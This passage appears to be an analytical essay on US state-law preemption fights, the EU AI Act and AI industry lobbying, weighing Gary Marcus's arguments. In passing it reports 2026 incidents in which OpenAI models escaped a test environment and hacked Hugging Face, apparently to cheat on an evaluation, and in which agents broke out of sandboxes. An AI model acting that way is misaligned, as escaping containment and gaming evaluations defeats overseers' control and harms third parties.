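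Marcus has cited the vote as close to unanimous opposition, which is accurate for that clause but not for preemption in general. Blackburn objected that Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed its own "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2025). Some of the 99 probably also saw nothing to gain from defending a deal that had already collapsed.

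### The White House tries alone

The idea of stopping state AI laws was back by November. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", there was an attempt to add a moratorium to the annual defense bill, and The Information reported that the White House was preparing to act without Congress. In *Mayday*, Marcus asked readers to call their representatives. The essay discusses the law less than the May letter did, but its argument is clearer. He wrote that replacing state standards with federal ones makes sense only if sensible federal standards exist, and that Congress had not brought anything serious to a vote.

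Trump signed his executive order on 11 December 2025. Its stated aim was a "minimally burdensome" national framework, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026). Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made broadband funding depend on whether states complied, as Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) recount in the Fortune article *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*. The defense bill, which became law a week later, did not preempt state AI laws.

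An executive order instructs federal officials. The Supremacy Clause gives priority over state law to the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, not to executive orders, so every state AI law remained in force on 12 December. To overturn one, government lawyers have to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. On the day of the signing, Marcus wrote in *A sad day for America* that the United States now had "essentially zero regulation". That was wrong, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. He also wrote that the order might not survive in court.

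The order still did some harm. The Justice Department intervened in a federal case against Colorado's AI act, a court stayed the act in April 2026, and Colorado replaced it with a milder one. It's hard to know how much of this the order caused, because Colorado's leaders had doubted the act since 2024 and its Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had told IAPP through a spokesman that he supported the moratorium. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* describes how the White House went back to Congress in March 2026 with a four-page framework asking it to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

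### The patchwork argument

The case for preemption is stronger than Marcus and his co-signatories allowed. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If New York and Illinois require different safety reports, the developer has to produce both, at about the same cost whether it has fifty employees or fifty thousand. Representative Laurel Lee of Florida argued in committee that big companies can cope with a patchwork of state laws but small ones can't. State laws also raise a democratic objection. When a company follows the strictest large state's rules everywhere because that is simplest, legislators in Sacramento are in effect writing the rules for people in Ohio who never voted for them.

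Frazier and Thierer also cite precedents. Congress stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes in 1978, from blocking telecommunications competition in 1996 and from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce in 1998. They argue that in the 1996 and 1998 cases, Congress relied on existing law rather than replacing the state rules with a new regime.

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, the full version of the letter by Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues, answered an earlier article by Frazier and Thierer. The signatories called the costs of regulation "trivial for trillion dollar companies", but that doesn't address the costs to startups. They noted that China regulates AI nationally more than the United States does and has caught up anyway, but this is evidence that a country can keep up under national rules, not under fifty sets of state rules.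 Their best reply was that Frazier and Thierer had offered a false choice between a patchwork of state laws and one coherent federal law, because nobody was proposing such a federal law and the actual alternative was almost no AI law.

The patchwork of state laws is also smaller than the number of bills suggests. State legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 but enacted just under 150. The laws on the most advanced models have converged. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds the transparency provisions in California, New York and Illinois substantially identical. Where the laws differ, a company can often comply with all of them by meeting the strictest rule. New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and California within 15 days, so a developer can report to both within 72 hours. This resolves the concern about contradictory duties,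 but not the one about Ohio. The airline precedent is weaker than it looks, because a federal agency continued to regulate safety after Congress barred states from regulating fares and routes.

### Did Marcus change his mind?

In August 2024, while urging Newsom to sign SB 1047, Marcus wrote that a "messy state-by-state patchwork" could "actually stifle AI development", and that nobody should want that. Nine months later, he was defending the states' right to create such a patchwork.

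The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The sentence about the patchwork opens by calling for federal legislation. In the 2025 letter, he and the others wrote that if Washington wanted to pass an AI or privacy law "with teeth, more power to them", and *Mayday* is explicit that the law must be strong. He ranks a strong federal law first, a patchwork second and no law last. Someone with those preferences should oppose a moratorium and welcome a good federal statute, even one that replaced state law.

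Some of Marcus's arguments are inconsistent with that ranking. If a patchwork of state laws could stifle AI, then the drawbacks of state regulation aren't trivial, and the signatories should have admitted this in their letter. The appeal to states' rights is a bigger problem. The signatories warned of a precedent in which whichever party holds federal power "makes all the rules", but that complaint applies just as well to a federal law that Marcus would like. He would do better to drop the appeal to states' rights and keep the argument from *Mayday*.

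### A test for 1,200 bills

The Fortune article of May 2026 goes some way towards this. Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor, and his co-authors propose that legislators first replace "AI" with "software" in a bill and ask whether existing law already deals with the harm. If it does, an attorney general can issue guidance and no new law is needed. If it doesn't, legislators should weigh the costs and benefits, including the effect on smaller competitors, and then check the bill's design, including whether it targets the party able to prevent the harm and whether the state has the staff to enforce it.

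Broad preemption fails this test because it would remove state laws against real harms such as AI-generated sexual images of children. Narrow preemption of conflicting compliance rules "might pass", but only with minimum federal standards that provide the protections of the state laws they displace. *Mayday* takes the same position in less detail. According to the article, deepfakes, election fraud and hiring discrimination mostly belong to the states, while oversight of frontier models, the most advanced ones, requires federal action or agreements among several states.

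That last item is a real shift for Marcus, who had campaigned for SB 1047, a single state's bill on frontier models. The tone has shifted too. In 2025 he had held up Colorado's act as a protection worth saving, but now he put his name to an article that called the act's audit mandates "onerous" and found that many state bills duplicate existing law. He had two co-authors, and it isn't clear who wrote which sentence. Their test is hard to apply, even for them. They say that state bills on automated hiring often duplicate federal civil rights law, but later list discriminatory automated hiring among the harms that existing law plainly fails to address.

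### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Three weeks later, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offered federal regulation in exchange for preempting state laws. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, and independent auditors would examine them under rules set by a federal agency. Fines could reach $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would preempt for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States would keep their laws on how people deploy and use AI, as well as general laws and common-law remedies.

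Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but he would vote against it as written. He objects to the phrase "specifically regulating", which no earlier preemption statute contains. Courts tend to look at what a state law does, whatever its wording. The Supreme Court once rejected a California restriction on meat sales because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots for children might count as a rule about development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be greater. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one.

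### One deepfake law under three federal plans

Montana lets a candidate sue over an election deepfake distributed within 60 days of the vote without a label saying that AI has significantly edited it. If, a month before an election, a political group posted an unlabeled deepfake video of a candidate taking a bribe, the candidate could seek damages and an order to stop the distribution, and the state's elections regulator could impose civil penalties.

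Under the moratorium the House passed, the candidate would probably have had no case under this law. The group could argue that Montana was regulating AI systems, and Cantwell's summary lists the law among those the moratorium would block. The candidate could answer that the law regulates videos, not systems. But the exception for general laws wouldn't help, because the law requires a label on a video edited with AI and not on the same video edited by hand. The criminal exception wouldn't help either, since the penalties are civil. Montana could have tried to keep the rule by making a violation a crime, so the bill would have encouraged criminal penalties even though it was meant to reduce regulation.

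The executive order doesn't affect the candidate's lawsuit. The Justice Department could challenge the law, but it would need legal grounds that the order doesn't provide. Montana's broadband funding might be at risk. The group's best defense would be the First Amendment, which could invalidate laws of this kind regardless of what happens with preemption.

Montana's law should survive under the Obernolte–Trahan draft. It concerns what people do with a model after its release, and the group could have complied by adding a label, without anyone changing how a model is trained. But the draft would remove other defenses against the same video. Texas forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing illegal deepfakes, and Bullock expects the draft to preempt that ban. The draft would also preempt part of a California law that makes large AI companies watermark what their systems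 generate, and replace it with voluntary federal standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). Montana could still punish the people who spread the video, but states would have less power over the companies whose tools were used to make it.

### December 2026

Congress has enacted none of these plans, and states have kept passing AI laws. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) counted 38 states that adopted them in 2025. Outside a budget bill, preemption needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore some Democrats, so Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, thinks it can't happen without a bipartisan compromise.

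Proposals to block state AI laws have become more favorable to the states since 2025. The moratorium would have blocked most of their AI laws for ten years and offered nothing in return. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would block only laws on development, for three years, and would add federal safety rules. Bullock expected members of both parties to oppose even that draft. Until Congress passes something, the administration can sue states over individual laws and threaten to withhold broadband money, as Trump set out in December 2025.

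## The EU AI Act and the record of industry lobbying

Marcus blames AI companies for much of the delay, accusing them of endorsing regulation in public while fighting actual bills in private. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (2025), he directed this accusation at Sam Altman. He wrote that while Altman was telling the Senate in May 2023 that he supported regulation, OpenAI was lobbying the EU to weaken its AI Act, and that by 2025 Altman was actively resisting regulation. Marcus had believed Altman in 2023 but now thought that was probably a mistake.

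Insincerity is harder to prove than lobbying, because letters, draft amendments and meeting records can show what a company asked for but seldom show whether its executives meant what they said in public.

### What the Act requires of foundation models

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, mostly regulates AI by use. It bans a few uses and attaches strict duties to "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. Foundation models, which companies train for many uses at once, don't fit that scheme, so the Act regulates them separately as "general-purpose AI models". Providers must document their models, inform the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The provider must then also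 test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

These rules are close to what Marcus had asked the Senate for, because they bind the developer before anyone is hurt. When they were in danger in November 2023, he called the draft Act "the closest thing we have to AI regulation with real teeth" in *Crisis point in AI?* and blamed the French and German leaders, Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz, for putting it at risk.

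### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

At the 2023 hearing, Altman proposed a government agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could revoke those licenses. A month later, Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page white paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022. Time magazine had obtained the paper through freedom of information requests.

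In the white paper, OpenAI argued that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" and worried that the draft would put all its general-purpose systems in that category by default. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work, and to rely on labeling instead. It wanted exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. It also wanted to update systems quickly for safety reasons without waiting for a new official assessment.

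OpenAI got much of what it lobbied for. The European Parliament left the disputed amendment out of its June 2023 position. Legislators also added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to lighten the burden on providers of general-purpose systems, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the changes.

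The white paper supports Marcus's argument less clearly than he suggests. OpenAI sent it eight months before Altman testified and two months before it released ChatGPT. Licensing the most powerful systems is also compatible with the view that GPT-3 wasn't high-risk. And Altman was open about his dislike of the Act. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, though he soon withdrew the threat.

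In place of the high-risk rules, OpenAI described its own safeguards at length and seemed to suggest that they were reason enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Leufer complained that OpenAI boasted of its safety work but refused to let legislators make that work a legal minimum. Marcus had attacked this "Trust us" approach in the Senate.

### Was it a late addition?

In December 2023, just after negotiators agreed on the Act, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that the regulation of foundation models had been "added late in the text". In *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, Marcus called this a flagrant lie. He wrote that the first mention of such models came from the French government in mid-May 2022.

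The date given for the first proposal to regulate general-purpose AI is correct. The Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), dated 13 May, contains new articles on general-purpose AI. Providers of systems that might be put to high-risk uses would have had to meet some of the high-risk requirements, including those on risk management, data and cybersecurity. A provider would have been exempt if it had ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith.

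However, Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records an earlier mention, a proposed article from November 2021 that would have kept general-purpose systems outside the Act unless someone used them for a high-risk purpose. The French text replaced it. Marcus's mistake helps his case, because the earlier date means governments had been arguing about these systems for two years.

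"From the French government" also needs qualifying, because France held the rotating presidency of the Council, and the presidency drafts compromises for all the member states. The text alone doesn't show what France itself wanted, although its digital minister, Cédric O, said in 2022 that "we need more regulation".

LeCun had a point about the rules that negotiators finally adopted, which were new even though the idea of regulating these models was older. The 2022 text had no separate category for foundation models and no computing threshold. Parliament introduced the category in 2023, and Perrigo wrote that June of its "late introduction", which OpenAI told Time it supported. Negotiators were still working out the tiers that autumn. LeCun's post was misleading, but Marcus had no good evidence that it was a lie.

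### Meetings, position papers and Mistral

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* gives the best-known figures on lobbying over the Act. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, found that by mid-October 2023 members of the European Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 of them with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials held 97 such meetings, 84 with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put industry's share of the Commission meetings at 78 percent for all of 2023.

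These figures show unequal access, but not what anyone asked for or whether officials agreed, and "industry" includes companies that would only buy AI. The position papers the group obtained from the Swedish government are better evidence. In them, Google and Microsoft both wanted to drop the duty to disclose copyrighted training material. Microsoft also asked negotiators to remove references to independent experts, whose review is central to Marcus's programme.

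Some of the opposition was public. In DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), a group of industry associations criticized the proposed rules. An open letter against the EU AI Act was also signed by 150 European companies.

The most influential lobbying may have come from Mistral, a French startup founded in spring 2023. It had 22 employees and the help of Cédric O, who had left government and argued that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that providers of foundation models regulate themselves. According to Agence Europe, companies would follow a code of conduct and publish technical information about their models and the results of bias studies.

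O's change of position and Mistral's access to Macron are on record. It is plausible to infer that Mistral changed France's policy, but a government hoping for a national AI champion had its own reasons to object. After Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in February 2024, some Green legislators asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying, though their request isn't evidence that it was. The French presidency's 2022 text had exempted small and medium-sized companies, so it would probably have spared Mistral.

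Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued that governments should regulate uses of AI, not the models themselves. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Mensch compared a foundation model to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, and governments ban the malware, not the language. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* replies that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models, which makes the model itself a product. A law that binds only the company using a model also puts the duty on the party less able to fulfill it. A company that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model, for example, usually can't inspect the training data or retrain the model.

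An incident in July 2026 exposed a bigger gap in Mensch's argument. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. No customer was using the models, so a law about customers' uses would not have covered the incident.

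### What the Act can enforce in late 2026

The December 2023 deal kept binding rules for foundation models, but Corporate Europe Observatory complained that it dropped most of what Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights. Mensch called the final Act "perfectly manageable". The Observatory also objected that only GPT-4 was large enough for the stricter duties, but by August 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz counted at least three models above 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's threshold.

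Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the enforcement powers, Marcus's "real teeth," don't apply to one of the clearest failures so far.

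### Jail for failing to foresee misuse

The campaign against SB 1047 was louder and less accurate. Startup founders signed a letter, organized by the accelerator Y Combinator, falsely claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The threat of jail came from the perjury clause in the June text. But as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) explains, perjury in California requires knowingly making a false statement. A developer who tests a model honestly and misses a danger has not committed perjury.

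Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a more careful version of this argument in a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August. The firm said officers would have to swear to judgments about how large a catastrophe might be and whether their precautions would prevent it. They might fear prosecution for omitting a remote possibility, so their lawyers would tell them to list every imaginable risk, making the certificates useless. The prediction about padded certificates is believable, and the firm supported it with research on financial disclosures. The fear of prosecution has less support. California's Penal Code does treat swearing without qualification to something one doesn't know to be true as equivalent to swearing to a known falsehood. An officer who swore flatly that a model was safe might therefore have risked prosecution, but not one who described what the tests had and hadn't shown. Wiener dropped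 the clause two weeks later anyway.

The rest of the letter is uneven. Andreessen Horowitz was right that "reasonable assurance" was vague, since the bill mostly explained what it did not mean, and that auditors had no agreed standards for measuring AI safety. The June wording also partly supported the firm's reading of the shutdown rule. But the firm claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", an error Brookings traces to a misreading of who counted as a developer. It also argued that the bill placed a tremendous burden on interstate commerce and that developers could escape the bill by leaving California, but if leaving were that easy, the burden on the rest of the country would be modest.

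Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and repeatedly claimed that developers would have to prove their models couldn't possibly be used for harm. That claim was also false. The firm and Y Combinator can be accused of misleading people about the bill, but they opposed it openly, so their campaign doesn't fit Marcus's charge of feigned support very well. In its letter, the firm granted only that regulation might be warranted to some extent.

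OpenAI fits the charge better, though its opposition was also public. In August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should handle the safety of frontier models. Former employees responded that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and that "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it", as quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*.

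### Who lobbied for preemption

The lobbying for the 2025 moratorium comes closer to fitting the part of the charge about what companies do in private. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to adopt the ten-year ban, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Much of the lobbying went through INCOMPAS, a trade association to which all four companies belong. Its head, the former congressman Chip Pickering, publicly defended the ban as important to the race with China. None of the four companies would comment, according to AppleInsider.

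Other companies were more open. Bloomberg Government's *State AI Regulation Ban Tucked Into Republican Tax, Fiscal Bill* (2025) names OpenAI, Meta and Google among those that had argued state rules would hold AI back. By August, seven weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, all three were preparing a new push.

Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* finds no mention of preemption in Microsoft's policy submission to the federal government that year, but the Financial Times's sources said the company's lobbyists were among those seeking the ban. This discrepancy is hard to interpret because a trade association can pursue a policy that some members care little about or even dislike. For example, Anthropic belonged to TechNet, another trade association, which suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until national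 standards existed, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly against the ten-year ban.

Spending totals are also inconclusive. Amelia Minkin of Issue One, a political reform group, reports that eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. That total covers all the issues they lobbied on, and the eight included TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which had concerns in Washington besides AI.

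### Companies that asked for rules

The largest developers split over SB 1047, so a blanket version of Marcus's charge is wrong. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. Anthropic helped weaken the bill by asking for the amendment that limited the attorney general's power to act before a disaster, and then supported the amended version. Amodei wrote to Newsom on 21 August 2024 that the amended bill was substantially improved and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

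OpenAI has supported some bills too. In 2024 it backed AB 3211, a California proposal on labeling AI-generated content. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to improve their cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could create a "moat" against smaller rivals, but that such protections may be necessary. The moat theory is weak as long as the duties apply only to large developers. OpenAI had another possible motive, since its models had hacked Hugging Face the month before.

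On 12 September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for greater government oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Two days later President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Public statements carry little risk, but contradicting a president who can retaliate is riskier than most. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), Timothy Noah agreed that the country needed regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

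A draft bill from Anthropic soon lent that warning some support. On 16 October Politico published the confidential draft, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under the draft, model evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

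The clause by Anthony Aguirre that Marcus had recommended in September would require a developer to show that it could control its system before building it. Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to prove that there was a danger and that it was imminent. This resembles the limit Anthropic had obtained in SB 1047. The company may sincerely believe that officials shouldn't act on speculative risks, but the rule would also make it very hard for them to stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

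### Telling disagreement from bad faith

A person can want AI regulation and still oppose a particular bill, as Marcus did in September 2026 when he opposed the Sanders–Casar ban. A bill may set a bad threshold, give power to the wrong level of government or impose burdens that outweigh its protections. A company may be right about such faults even if it would save money by defeating the bill.

A company reveals more by what it does after lawmakers have met its objection. Anthropic passed this test in 2024, when it obtained many of its changes to SB 1047 and then told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having. OpenAI did worse. It had said that Washington should regulate frontier safety, but Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that Altman, instead of pressing for binding rules, argued in the Senate in May 2025 against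 regulation that might hold the country back in its race with China. That year OpenAI also fought SB 53, a much lighter bill than SB 1047. Marcus's case against OpenAI is stronger here than in the Brussels white paper, though Altman could have changed his mind about China.

Private documents would be more useful than further speeches for judging whether a company is acting in bad faith. If a company praised outside testing in public while its lobbyists asked legislators to delete it from a bill, that would be good evidence. The Microsoft papers show the company's private lobbying, but the comparison also requires a public promise from Microsoft to accept independent experts. A bill to add monitoring during training to SB 53 would be a useful test of OpenAI, because its lobbyists would have to support the rule the company requested or explain what was wrong with the text.
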